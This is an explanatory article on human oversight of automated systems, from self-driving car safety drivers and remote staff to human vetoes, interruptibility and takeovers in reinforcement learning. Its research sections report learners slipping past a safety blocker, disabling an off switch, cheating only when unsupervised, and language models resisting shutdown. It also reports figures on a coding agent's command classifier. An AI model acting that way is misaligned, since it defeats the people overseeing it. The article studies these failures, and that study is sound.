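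Until the autumn of 2017, Uber put two people in each car. One watched the road while the other recorded unusual events on a laptop. Uber then introduced a tablet that made recording simpler and gave both jobs to one person, which let it run more cars. If two people each look away 34% of the time, independently of each other, both are looking away at once about 12% of the time. Under the old arrangement the figure was probably higher, because the second person had a laptop to look at, but that person would have noticed if the driver was watching a television show.

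### What changed after the crash

Uber stopped testing on public roads the next day, and Arizona's governor suspended its testing there a week later. Uber resumed in December 2018 on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, with a second person back in each car. When the driver looked away for several seconds, a new camera system alerted the driver and sent a report to a supervisor. The factory braking stayed on. Uber's software no longer delayed braking, and it braked even when a crash was unavoidable.

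Uber reported that removing the delay had not increased false alarms. However, it had also lowered its top testing speed from 45 miles per hour to 25, so the result is weak evidence of how often the software would brake needlessly at the old speed.

The NTSB aimed most of its recommendations at the stage before a test car reaches the road. It asked the federal road-safety regulator, NHTSA, to make companies submit safety assessments, which were then voluntary, and to check whether the companies' plans included adequate monitoring of drivers' attention. It asked Arizona to require an application explaining how a company would deal with inattentive drivers, and to have experts review it before granting a permit. It asked the national association of state vehicle regulators to encourage other states to do the same. It also asked Uber to finish setting up a formal system for managing safety.

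A permit review can keep a company from starting tests in which a single bored person is the last safeguard, though it can't stop a car that is about to hit someone.

### A car that stopped, then moved again

Once a company removes the driver, the software has to bring the car to a safe state by itself. The industry calls this state a "minimal risk condition". It often means a complete stop, and the software must be working to reach it. In October 2021, the driving software in a Pony.ai test car shut itself down over tiny rounding errors that didn't matter, and the shutdown caused a crash. The car hit a street sign within 2.5 seconds, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026).

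A self-driving car can stop after a collision and still cause further harm. On 2 October 2023, a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and knocked her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car hit her and stopped, then moved again and dragged her 20 feet (about six metres).

After a minor collision, it often makes sense for a car to move out of the traffic lane. Cruise's car had a person underneath it, so the only safe option was to stay where it was, but the software followed its programmed response and moved the car.

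The Cruise car had no equivalent of a factory machine's manual reset, so it could move again without anyone confirming that the space beneath it was clear. Requiring that check after every collision would leave cars blocking the road after trivial bumps until somebody inspected them. But a company could require it only after collisions in which the software can't account for a person it has just detected nearby.

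The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses self-driving cars in the state, withdrew Cruise's permit after claims that the company had misrepresented the crash by pausing a video before the part that showed the dragging. Cruise never regained permission to operate without a human driver, and General Motors later ended the taxi service.

### Waymo in the San Francisco power failure

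The opposite problem occurred on 20 December 2025, when a power failure put out traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Driverless taxis run by Waymo, a sister company of Google, stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing (Mijares Torres, 2025, *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage*).

Waymo had programmed its cars to treat a dead traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But they sometimes asked remote staff to confirm that it was safe to go, and during the blackout the staff fell behind on these requests, which left cars waiting. Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) quotes a Waymo statement that the blackout produced "a concentrated spike" in requests.

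The California State Assembly counted 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo 31 times to get cars moved, and one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold. The mayor eventually contacted Waymo's chief executive personally to demand that the company take its cars off the streets.

Unlike a veto, a confirmation request required somebody to agree before Waymo's cars would move. Waiting is more cautious for a single car at a confusing junction, but it also leaves cars stationary when there are too few staff to respond.

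### When a whole fleet stops at once

A single self-driving car can stop safely because other drivers can go around it, a remote worker can deal with it and a tow truck can reach it. When hundreds of cars stop for the same reason, they block the road for other drivers and tow trucks, and remote workers can't deal with them all.

When remote staff are short, a backlog of requests can build up quickly. Suppose that 20 remote workers each need 30 seconds to answer a request, so they can answer 40 a minute. If the cars send 30 a minute, few of them wait long. If a blackout raises this to 50, the queue grows by 10 a minute. After half an hour there are 300 unanswered requests, and a car that joins the queue will wait seven and a half minutes. While it waits, it may block other cars, which then need help as well.

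Stanford's Center for Internet and Society pointed out that some of the stopped Waymos were blocking one another. To clear that kind of jam, someone may have to move certain cars first, which is difficult if the software and the remote staff treat each car as a separate problem.

The threshold rule from the first section also applies here, because each stopped car leaves less room on the road and makes the next needless stop more disruptive. A car that should wait for confirmation on an ordinary evening might do better to proceed carefully, or turn into a side street, when dozens of others have already stopped.

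Waymo's response went partly in this direction. The trade publication Smart Cities Dive reported that during the blackout, Waymo told its cars to pull over and park, then brought them back to their depots in waves. Waymo also announced a software update to help cars cross dark junctions "more decisively". This should reduce needless stops, but a car that hesitates less at a dark junction also has less protection against its own mistakes.

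Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University who studies autonomous vehicles, told Insurance Journal that regulators should now demand proof that the cars could cope with an earthquake. The concern is reasonable because the December power failure also disrupted mobile phone networks. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) warned that hundreds of stopped cars could get in the way during a disaster.

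Several more mass stoppages followed in 2026, with different causes:

- On the evening of 31 March, more than 100 cars run by Apollo Go, the taxi service of the Chinese company Baidu, stopped in Wuhan. Some passengers stayed inside for up to 90 minutes, either because they couldn't open the doors or because they were afraid to step out into heavy traffic, according to Spooky (2026), in *Over 100 Self-Driving Robotaxis Stop Working Simultaneously*.
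- On 4 July, dozens of Waymos got stuck in traffic after a firework display in San Francisco. Some ran out of charge and needed towing, as The Machine Record's *Dozens of Waymo robotaxis were stranded in heavy post-fireworks traffic* describes.
- On 18 November, Waymo paused its service in the San Francisco Bay Area after floods stranded several cars. It had followed the forecast and reduced its fleet beforehand, but a car still blocked a flooded junction, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*.

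Better software for dark traffic lights would have prevented none of these. Reducing the fleet before a storm is probably the most broadly useful of Waymo's measures, since cars in a depot can't block roads, but it works only for predictable emergencies. The stoppages in Wuhan and during the December blackout came without warning.

### What remote staff can and can't order

California's rules distinguish two kinds of remote worker. A remote driver takes over the car from a distance, steering, braking or accelerating in real time. A remote assistant leaves the driving to the software but can give the car information or advice, set it a new goal, or instruct it to fall back to a minimal risk condition. For example, if a car can't detect whether a lane is closed, an assistant might instruct it to take another route.

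Under regulations that the California DMV adopted in April 2026, both kinds of worker must be able to immobilise the car, bring it to a controlled stop and follow instructions from police and firefighters. The DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* applies these requirements to cars in commercial service as well as test cars.

All of this assumes that the car can receive the order and carry it out. A remote assistant can't move a car with a flat battery, and neither kind of worker can do much for a car that has lost its connection.

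The rules also barely address how long remote staff can concentrate. Remote drivers of heavy trucks may drive for at most 11 hours within a 14-hour shift. Conventional taxi drivers also have a limit, but the California State Assembly notes that remote drivers of vehicles other than heavy trucks do not. Remote staff may also work outside the United States, because the DMV accepts foreign driving licences. Uber's experience suggests that a company should worry about the attention of anyone whose job is to wait for a rare problem, and being far from the danger is unlikely to help.

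### What police and firefighters can demand

The blackout showed that the people who needed the cars moved could not move them themselves. Dispatchers had a phone number to call, but nobody was required to answer it quickly. California had already passed a law on the subject in 2024, and the DMV's 2026 regulations put it into practice. The emergency provisions took effect on 1 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Autonomous vehicle regulations establishing oversight and enforcement requirements*.

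Companies must now keep a dedicated emergency line open whenever their cars are on public roads. Staff who can see the car's situation must answer within 30 seconds. Each car also needs a two-way voice link, so that a firefighter beside it can speak to someone who can move it. If a car has a manual override, the company must explain to emergency services how to use it.

Local emergency officials can also order an entire fleet out of an area. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) explains that a company has two minutes after receiving the order to direct its cars to leave, and no others may enter until the order ends. The officials decide how long the order lasts and can extend it.

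These powers would have helped only partly in December 2025. An order to leave works only on cars that can still drive. Phone calls and voice links need a working network, which a serious disaster might disable. To answer every call within 30 seconds, a company must keep enough staff for its worst day, even though they would have little to do on most days.

Police have a weaker tool, the "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance". Since July 2026, an officer who sees a driverless car break a traffic law has been able to issue one to the manufacturer, which has 72 hours to respond, according to the legal blog Inside Global Tech. If the driving seemed dangerous, the officer can mark the notice as a priority, which shortens the deadline for passing it to the DMV to 24 hours. The notice carries no set penalty, and the California State Assembly found it unclear what the DMV would do with one.

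Companies must also report every "vehicle immobilization", including whether the car blocked an emergency vehicle and whether several of the company's cars stopped at the same time. The definition covers a car that stops in a traffic lane and can't continue until somebody retrieves it or drives it, in person or remotely, so a car that blocks a junction for ten minutes and then continues on a remote assistant's advice doesn't seem to count. That could leave out many of the stops caused by a queue for confirmation, the main problem in the blackout.

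The DMV's own powers became more precise. When Cruise's cars were blocking emergency vehicles in August 2023, the department could only suspend or revoke the company's permit. It considered this too drastic and persuaded Cruise to halve its fleet instead. It can now restrict a company's fleet size, hours, roads or weather conditions, and the company can ask it to lift a restriction by submitting data showing that the problem is fixed. In November 2026, the DMV called Waymo's cars an "imminent hazard" and barred them from freeways after they drove through construction zones (Kelety, 2026, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*). The cars were still carrying passengers on city streets the next day, until the flooding began.

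Another California law will add fines of up to $10,000 when a driverless car obstructs emergency services for more than 30 minutes, and will require companies to provide stronger operator support from 2028, according to IBTimes UK's *California Robotaxi Law 2028* (2026). The fines give companies a reason to move their cars within 30 minutes, but a house fire can do most of its damage in less time.

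## Human vetoes and interruptions while a program learns by trial and error

Uber's test driver was watching software that could already drive most of the time. A program that learns by trial and error starts without that ability, and it normally learns that an action is disastrous by taking it. This is harmless in a simulator, but a robot or a car could injure somebody before it learned to avoid the action. One remedy is for a person to watch and veto the worst actions. Somebody then has to keep watching for as long as the danger lasts, and the program learns from the vetoes along with the rest of its experience.

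### Blocking moves in three Atari games

Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, tried this on Atari video games, which were then a common test for reinforcement learning. Nobody minds if a program loses a million games of Pong, so the researchers chose one outcome in each game and treated it as a catastrophe:

- In Pong, the program moves its paddle close to the bottom of the screen.
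- In Space Invaders, it shoots its own defensive barriers.
- In Road Runner, it loses a life on the first level, usually by touching the Coyote that chases it.

Two of the researchers watched the program play for about four and a half hours. They slowed the games so they could keep up. At each step they saw the screen and the program's proposed move. If the move was catastrophic, they substituted a safe one, and the program received a penalty instead of its usual reward.

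They then used the record of their decisions to train a "Blocker", a classifier that predicted from the screen image and the proposed move whether a person would have vetoed the move. The Blocker took over for the remaining 12 to 24 hours of training, which ran at full speed. The researchers set it to veto a move even when it was far from certain, because blocking a safe move did much less harm than allowing a catastrophe.

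Without oversight, the programs caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. With blocking, they caused none in Pong or Space Invaders and still learned to play well. In Road Runner, the death rate fell from 50 to 1 per 10,000 frames.

The researchers made the job easier by choosing catastrophes that a person could prevent at the last moment. Losing a point in Pong is different, because the decisive mistake may come hundreds of frames earlier, when no single move looks worth vetoing.

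### Why the Blocker had to stay on

Blocking a program's actions for a few hours and then relying on penalties would require less supervision. Saunders and colleagues also tested this in Pong and Road Runner, with a penalty larger than anything the program could gain by causing a catastrophe. These programs caused far fewer catastrophes than unsupervised ones, but they never stopped causing them completely.

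In Pong, the cause was "catastrophic forgetting", the tendency of neural networks to lose what they learned earlier as new training changes their weights. A program that had mastered the game rarely went near the forbidden zone, so its new training included few examples of the penalty. Its probability of making a catastrophic move kept drifting, from one in a billion to as high as 30%. When the researchers froze its weights and made it always choose its top-rated move, it attempted no catastrophic moves.

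This suggests that a blocker matters most while the weights are still changing. *CBF-RL* (2025) also suggests this. It trained a humanoid robot with a safety filter that corrected its movements, and adjusted its rewards to favour safe behaviour. The finished robot avoided obstacles and climbed stairs without the filter. However, the designers wrote the filter's rules by hand, which is practical for avoiding obstacles but not for every danger a person would recognise on sight.

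### How a program got past the Blocker

An early version of the Road Runner Blocker failed badly. Programs that play this game often learn that dying at the right moment lets them repeat part of the first level, where points are easier to get than on the second. The Blocker prevented the usual way of doing this, but after about 16 million frames the program found another. It ran along the very top of the screen to the right-hand corner and waited there for the Coyote. The Blocker's training images probably contained little that looked like this, and it let the moves through. The death rate rose almost to that of a program with no oversight.

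The program didn't need a representation of the Blocker, because it made random variations and the rewards reinforced whichever ones worked. A blocker that misses one dangerous situation in a thousand may be good enough against accidents, but a learner that is rewarded in the missed situation will keep returning to it.

The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the 20,000 labelled frames and retrained the Blocker, which cut the death rate by a factor of 20. The Pong Blocker did not have this problem. It even stopped a program that had previously earned rewards for entering the forbidden zone, probably because "too close to the bottom" is a simple rule with few loopholes.

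### What the watching would cost in harder tasks

Saunders and colleagues estimated the human time needed to train a Blocker as

C = t × ρ × N

where t is the time a person takes to judge one observation, N is the number of catastrophic examples that the Blocker needs, and ρ is the number of observations the person must watch for each catastrophic one. In Pong, t was 0.8 seconds, ρ was 166 and N was 120, which gives about 4.4 hours.

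Supervising the program took little time because it kept trying to enter the forbidden zone. Once it had learned to avoid the zone, ρ rose to around 100,000. If the researchers had started with a program that already avoided the zone this well, collecting the same 120 examples would have taken 110 days of continuous watching. In a harder game, Montezuma's Revenge, a program might need 100 million frames just to reach all the ledges it could fall from. The researchers estimated that watching this would take a year or more, and concluded that their method would not scale.

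Researchers have suggested using programs that seek out catastrophes early in training, when a person is there to block them, or calling the person only when the program nears something dangerous or unfamiliar. The second approach needs a way to decide when to call that never misses a new kind of catastrophe, which is nearly as hard as the original problem.

### Learned blockers since 2017

Blocking unsafe actions during training is now a textbook technique. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes "shields", which reject or modify an action before it takes effect, and "recovery policies", which learn to steer a system out of risky situations. Newer systems also automate more of the human's role. *UniIntervene++* (2026) describes a learned agent that decides when to intervene in a robot's actions, what to do, and when to hand control back. A person can take over as a last resort.

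*StepSafe* (2026) trains a monitor for AI agents by replaying recorded tasks and having it judge every action. The monitor gets credit for preventing harm only if it intervenes before the harm occurs, and a replay ends if an unsafe action passes the last step at which anyone could have prevented it. This targets dangers like losing a point in Pong, where intervening at the last moment is too late.

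The largest comparison between human and automated vetoes comes from Claude Code, a deployed agent that writes and runs code on a user's computer. It used to ask for approval before running most commands, and users approved 97% of the requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). In August 2026, Anthropic began handing these decisions to a classifier by default. The classifier is a language model with written instructions on what counts as dangerous and what the user has authorised, whereas the Atari Blocker imitates a record of human vetoes.

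Before the change, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers do coding tasks, and swapped one approval request in each session for a clearly dangerous command. The testers blocked 13.6% of these commands, and the classifier blocked 89%. The testers' rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests, the same kind of decline in vigilance that the NTSB described in people who monitor reliable machines.

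The 2017 Blocker imitated a careful person's vetoes with less human labor. In Anthropic's evaluation, the automated veto did much better than the human testers. But the testers worked in a test environment, where a bad approval could not damage anything of their own, and Anthropic was evaluating its own product. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* concedes that the classifier is arguably a step backwards for someone who actually checks every action.

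In the same account, a quick first filter blocked 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of dangerous ones. Adding a second stage, which rechecks the actions the first one flags, cut needless vetoes to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%. The miss rates come from only 52 real cases, so 17% is about nine actions.

Two features of the design make it harder for an agent to do what the Road Runner program did. The classifier can't see the agent's explanations, so the agent can't use them to win its approval. Decisions also return to the user after three vetoes in a row or 20 in a session, whereas the Road Runner program had millions of frames in which to find a gap in the vetoes.

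### When interruptions change the task

Saunders and colleagues penalised a vetoed move because the veto meant the move was bad. People also stop machines for reasons unrelated to the machine's choices, such as maintenance or the weather, and a learner can draw the wrong lesson from these stops.

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that can either sort boxes indoors, for a reward of 0.6, or go outside and carry boxes in, for a reward of 1.0. Its owners set the second reward higher because that job matters more. But it rains half the time, and when it does, someone shuts the robot down in the yard and brings it inside, so it gets no reward. The average reward for going outside is therefore 0.5, and a robot that learns from this average will stay indoors, which its owners didn't want.

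Whether a robot learns this depends on how it updates its estimates. Many reinforcement-learning programs keep a "Q-value" for each action in each situation, which is an estimate of the total reward that will follow. Going outside earns nothing in itself, so its Q-value must come from what the robot can do next. In the yard, "carry box" has a value of 1.0 and "shut down" has a value of 0. Two standard algorithms use these numbers differently:

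- Q-learning takes the value of the best action available in the yard, whatever the robot actually did there.
- Sarsa takes the value of the action that the robot actually performed. (The name stands for "state, action, reward, state, action".)

In both cases the update is

new estimate = old estimate + α × (r + γ × V − old estimate)

Here r is the immediate reward, V is the value taken from the next situation, α sets how far each experience moves the estimate, and γ discounts later rewards. Suppose that the robot already knows the values in the yard, that there is no discounting (γ = 1), and that α gives every trip equal weight. The estimates for going outside then develop as follows:

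| Trip | Weather | Action in the yard | Q-learning | Sarsa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Dry | Carry box | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | Rain | Shut down | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| 3 | Dry | Carry box | 1.0 | 0.67 |
| 4 | Rain | Shut down | 1.0 | 0.5 |

Sarsa's estimate settles around 0.5, below the 0.6 for indoor work, so the robot stays indoors. It would prefer going out only if people interrupted fewer than 40% of its trips. With Q-learning, the robot keeps going out, because Q-learning calculates its estimate as if the robot will be free to choose the best action when it gets there.

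The Q-learning robot earns less reward than it would indoors. Orseau and Armstrong consider its behaviour correct because they assume that the owners have chosen the rewards properly and that the interruptions are not part of the task. If rain ruined the robot's motors, the owners would have to include that damage in the reward, since the robot wouldn't infer it from being carried inside.

### What the proof requires

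Orseau and Armstrong call a learner "safely interruptible" if, despite repeated interruptions, its own policy eventually becomes as good as the best policy for the uninterrupted task. Such a learner behaves as though nobody will ever interrupt it again, so it has no incentive to avoid or seek interruptions.

A learning algorithm is safely interruptible if human interruptions don't keep it from learning the behavior that would be best without them. "Safely Interruptible Agents" (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) proves that Q-learning has this property and that Sarsa doesn't. Sarsa can be fixed with a small change to its update. When somebody interrupts the robot, the update uses an action drawn from the robot's own policy instead of the one the person imposed.

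The proof for Q-learning assumes a finite number of situations, each reachable from all the others, and rewards that stay within fixed limits. It also requires that the updates shrink at a suitable rate and that the robot try every action in every situation infinitely often, while making fewer and fewer random choices. The guarantee covers only the result of learning after unlimited experience, not how long learning takes.

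The robot needs to try everything, but if people always stopped it at the same spot, it could never learn what the other actions there would lead to. In the proof, the robot therefore ignores some presses of the button. In one schedule that works, the chance that a press takes effect is 1 − c/√n, where n is the number of times the robot has been in that situation and c is a constant between 0 and 1. With c = 1, the button works 90% of the time after 100 visits and 99% after 10,000. A smaller c makes the button more reliable from the start but slows exploration.

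An emergency stop has to work every time, so no factory could accept such a button as one. If people pressed a proper emergency stop every time a robot reached a particular situation, the proof would not cover that robot.

### Recording the right action

In *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), Leike, Martic and colleagues tested interruptibility in a small simulated warehouse. A program had to pass through a corridor where it had a 50% chance of being held until the end of the run, but it could take a longer route over a button that disabled the interruption. The algorithm A2C, which like Sarsa learns from the results of following its current policy, learned to press the button, while Rainbow, a descendant of Q-learning, did not.

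Rainbow's result depended on what the software recorded when an interruption replaced the program's chosen move with a different one. The training record had to contain the replacement, and the researchers had to change their code to make sure it did.

Suppose that on rainy days the warehouse robot's record contains "carry box, reward 0" instead of "shut down, reward 0". The value of "carry box" then falls to 0.5, and the Q-learning robot stays indoors as well. A power cut could easily produce such a record, because the software may log the command it sent without registering that the motors never carried it out. The stop signal therefore needs to reach the training record as well as the motors while a robot is still learning.

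Developers can also use the record of a veto to teach the program. Saunders and colleagues did this by attaching their penalty to the move the program had proposed.

Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, found that the algorithms that ignored interruptions also failed to avoid damaging themselves. In one of their tests, a program could drink a bottle of whisky for a small reward, after which most of its moves became random. The algorithms that left their off switch alone drank the whisky, while the others avoided it but disabled the switch. An algorithm that treats its choices as always taking effect doesn't account for either interruptions or damage to itself.

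Langlois and Everitt also tested a supervisor that simulated a program's behaviour before letting it do a real task, and cancelled the task if the program cheated in the simulation. Q-learning cheated in both settings, so the supervisor kept catching it. Ordinary Sarsa stayed in the simulation, where cheating carried no penalty. An evolutionary algorithm, which keeps whichever complete policies score best, behaved well in the simulation and cheated in the real task in all 100 training runs. They argue that the Q-learning result is preferable despite its low score, because it shows the supervisor that something is wrong with the rewards.

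### Learning only to avoid being stopped

Even when a stop means that the program made a mistake, it doesn't show what the program should have done instead. Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026), in *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, trained a simulated lander with an emergency stop that triggered when the craft descended too fast near the ground. A method that rewarded only avoiding stops taught the lander to stay away from the ground. Their own method penalised stops but also kept the new policy close to an earlier, imperfect one that contained some information about how to land, and the lander trained this way completed the task.

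Other programs learn too little from an override. Policy-gradient methods adjust a policy directly, making well-rewarded actions more likely. Orseau and Armstrong left open whether methods of this general kind could be made safely interruptible. *Efficient Soft Actor-Critic with LLM-Based Action-Level Guidance for Continuous Control* (2026) shows that when another controller overrides such a policy, the overridden steps contribute nothing to its training. The policy can therefore stay unreliable in the situations where it most often needs correcting, which would be dangerous if the developers later removed the override.

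### Systems that can reason about the stop

A safely interruptible learner acts as though nobody will interrupt it, so it can't prepare for a stop. Orseau and Armstrong mention a robot that people switch off at 2 a.m. every night. Its owners would want it to put down its load beforehand, but it might start a long job at 1:55. Orseau and Armstrong suggest that scheduled stops may need a completely different solution. A robot has to anticipate a stop to prepare for it, but then it may also find ways to avoid being stopped.

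Orseau and Armstrong extended their result to an idealised learner far more capable than Q-learning, in any deterministic world that a computer could simulate, so capability alone doesn't break the guarantee. But that learner, too, plans as if it will choose all its future actions itself. *The Veto Variable* (2026) stresses that the guarantee applies to particular algorithms, not to AI agents in general.

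An agent that includes the off switch in its plans is a different case. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) considers agents that maximise a single running total of reward and can shut themselves down or tamper with that reward. It proves that no choice of reward makes such an agent meet all five proposed conditions for accepting human correction in every environment where it can do these things.

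Language models can also learn about a stop without experiencing one, for example from a warning message. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) examines an experiment in which models learned partway through a series of questions that asking for the next one would shut them down. Some models found ways to carry on, but most of the results for twelve of the models could count as evidence against widespread resistance.

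## Operators who take over a robot while it gathers training data

Unlike a veto, a takeover lets the operator show the robot what it should have done. If the operator steers the robot out of trouble, the recording contains an example of how to recover. Takeovers therefore both protect the equipment and teach the robot, but the best time to take over for one purpose is often a bad time for the other.

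### Why copying demonstrations isn't enough

The simplest way to train a robot from human examples is behavioural cloning. An operator performs a task several times by remote control, and the robot's policy learns to reproduce the operator's action in each recorded situation. Good operators rarely make mistakes, so the recordings contain few examples of how to recover from one. This leads to compounding error, in which a small error puts the robot in a situation slightly different from any in the recordings, making its next action more likely to be wrong too.

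Compounding error gets worse quickly as tasks get longer. Suppose a robot has a 0.1% chance of slipping at each step and never recovers from a slip. On average, it will spend about 5 steps off course in a 100-step task and about 19 in a 200-step task. If it could recover within five steps of each slip, the averages would be about 0.5 and 1. More demonstrations of flawless work might make slips rarer, but they wouldn't teach the robot to recover.

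In 2011, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell published DAgger, a method that collects examples from the situations a learner's own actions lead to. An expert supplies the correct action at every step, but the machine doesn't always carry it out. At each step, a weighted coin toss determines whether the machine follows the expert or a partly trained policy, the "novice" (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, *HG-DAgger*, 2018). The novice then trains on the enlarged set of examples, and the process repeats.

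When a car responds to a human driver's steering only some of the time, the driver may experience this as a delay and overcorrect. In Kelly and colleagues' test of DAgger, the car followed the human on 85% of steps in the first round of training, but on only 44% in the fifth. Learning became unstable in the later rounds, and the researchers suspect that the drivers' steering had got worse.

HG-DAgger (for "human-gated"), an alternative to DAgger, lets a human expert decide when to take over. The system being trained drives until the expert judges the situation unsafe. The expert then has full control until they hand it back, and only these recoveries go into the training data. In simulated driving, the method learned faster and more steadily than DAgger or behavioural cloning. Kelly and colleagues warn that it doesn't suit tasks in which a person can't quickly recognise danger and react.

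### One pass through the training loop

HG-DAgger trains the robot to imitate its teacher, so the teacher's skill limits what it can learn. HIL-SERL, a system from the University of California, Berkeley, uses takeovers in reinforcement learning instead. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, used it to train robot arms to assemble parts of a computer and to whip a block out of a Jenga tower. Training took between 1 and 2.5 hours on most tasks. It works as follows:

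1. The operator records 20 to 30 demonstrations, which go into a demonstration store. The team also trains a classifier to recognise when the task is complete. Completion earns a reward, and nothing else does.
2. The current policy moves the arm, with some randomness so that it tries new actions.
3. When the operator sees trouble, they push or twist a SpaceMouse, a knob that moves in every direction. Its commands replace the policy's. Some later systems use a button or foot pedal to switch control.
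4. The software records the situation, the action, the reward and the next situation. For a corrected step, it records the operator's action.
5. Every step goes into an online store. Corrected steps also go into the demonstration store.
6. A separate program, the learner, draws equal numbers of examples from the two stores. It updates its estimates of how valuable each action is (the Q-values of the previous section), then adjusts the policy towards actions with higher values.
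7. The learner periodically sends the new policy to the arm, and the operator steps in less often as the policy improves.

Keeping corrections in both stores makes the learner use them more often. Suppose the demonstrations contain 2,000 steps and the robot has since made 10,000 more, 1,000 of them corrections. The demonstration store now holds 3,000 steps, a third of them corrections. If the learner draws 128 examples from each store, it will get about 43 corrections from the demonstration store and 13 from the online store. Each corrected step is more than four times as likely to appear as a step the robot took by itself.

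The learner calculates its estimates as if the robot's own policy will choose the next action, even if the operator was steering at the time. Orseau and Armstrong's fix to Sarsa does the same, but their proof doesn't cover neural networks that work from camera images.

With the same amount of human data, HIL-SERL's policies succeeded about twice as often as policies trained by imitation, and finished 1.8 times as fast. In *SHaRe-RL*, Stranghöner, Hartmann and colleagues (2025) measured how much the takeovers contribute. They trained an arm to insert industrial connectors with a clearance of 0.2 to 0.4 millimetres, using scripted movements for the easier parts of the job. After three hours of training, it succeeded in all 20 test attempts. A version trained with demonstrations but no takeovers succeeded in 45% of attempts. The fully trained arm needed 3.5 seconds per connector, compared with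 4.5 for an expert operating it by hand.

### Measuring the share of human control

Researchers usually measure an operator's workload as the share of steps under human control. Yin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How to Learn from What a Human Would Avoid?*, calculate it over the five most recent attempts:

share = (u<sub>1</sub> + u<sub>2</sub> + … + u<sub>5</sub>) / (T<sub>1</sub> + T<sub>2</sub> + … + T<sub>5</sub>)

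Here u is the number of steps in an attempt that the operator controlled, and T is the total number of steps in that attempt. For example:

| Attempt | Total steps | Human-controlled steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 40 |
| 2 | 100 | 30 |
| 3 | 80 | 10 |
| 4 | 60 | 0 |
| 5 | 60 | 0 |

The share is 80/400, or 20%. If the robot completes a sixth attempt in 50 steps without help, the first attempt drops out of the calculation and the share falls to 40/350, or about 11%.

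This measure counts a long rescue more heavily than a brief correction, so it can change much less than the number of takeovers. In *Q-OIL*, Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) compared two methods of training a two-armed robot to put a bottle into the side pocket of a backpack. The better method reduced the number of takeovers from 36 to 17, but reduced the human share only from 25.2% to 18.1%.

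The human share of control can fall because the operator has become more tolerant or given up, even if the robot isn't improving, so the robot also needs a test without help. Yin and colleagues trained a robotic hand to pull open a drawer, and their method ended with a human share of 1.8%, compared with 11.3% for a simpler method. They then disabled the takeover pedal, kept the emergency stop, and ran 20 attempts with each method. The new method succeeded 19 times and the simpler one 15 times. They had only one operator and one training run per method, so some of the difference could be luck.

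### How good are the corrections?

HG-DAgger treats every correction as an example to copy. In November 2026, Teegavarapu and colleagues tested this assumption with eight people experienced in operating robots remotely. Each supervised a simulated arm as it learned three tasks, for 24 training runs in total. The researchers judged the corrections against value estimates from a separate policy for each task, which they had trained until it performed well.

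By this standard, the human's action was better than the robot's in only 51.8% to 69.9% of corrections, depending on the participant. In 30.1% of takeovers, the arm ended up further from completing the task than when the person stepped in. People also did worse when correcting the robot than when demonstrating. Their demonstrated actions implied that the task would take 1.91 times as many steps as the reference policy's choice, and their corrections 3.16 times as many. This is understandable, since corrections often have to start from less convenient positions than demonstrations do.

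These figures probably understate people's skill somewhat. An object may have good grasps on both sides, but a person who chooses the left scores badly if the reference policy has learned to use the right. The participants also had to work from two camera views on a screen. Still, the results are poor enough that a robot shouldn't copy every correction.

Participants tended to take over after the robot's progress had stalled, not immediately after a bad action. The action that caused the trouble may therefore come well before the takeover in the recording.

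Q-OIL, the method that the researchers built on these findings, gives a small bonus reward for each corrected step, which encourages the robot to explore in the direction the person suggested. Reinforcement learning normally passes value back to earlier steps, so a robot could learn to get into trouble because a rewarded rescue follows. To prevent this, Q-OIL keeps two sets of value estimates, one with the bonus and one without, and uses the one without to value what comes next. The two-armed robot packed the bottle in 15 of 30 test attempts with Q-OIL, while an alternative that combined imitation with ordinary reinforcement learning never succeeded.

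*Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* (Zhao, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes a method in which the robot follows its operators more closely where their movements are more consistent. When people pick up a decorative knot, they all make much the same movement, so the robot stays close to it. When they try to get the loop over a small hook, their movements vary widely, so the robot relies more on its own estimates of what works. After an hour of training, the robot hung the knot every time. HG-DAgger's success rate on the same task fell to 40% as flawed corrections accumulated.

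### Taking over a humanoid

Taking over a humanoid is harder because the operator has to control a whole body and two hands with many joints. *ROVE* (2026), from the robotics division of the Chinese carmaker XPENG, describes a procedure that needs two people. A supervisor pauses the robot's policy when the robot seems about to fail. An operator in a motion-capture suit and virtual-reality headset then copies the robot's pose as closely as possible, and the supervisor hands over control.

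Even skilled operators hesitate or pull the robot's hands back when they first take over. The researchers call this the "adaptation stage" and place the penalty for the failure at the end of it, so that the robot doesn't learn the hesitation as part of the recovery. Moving the penalty to the start of the takeover, with other settings equal, cut the success rate at wiping a whiteboard from 65% to 50%.

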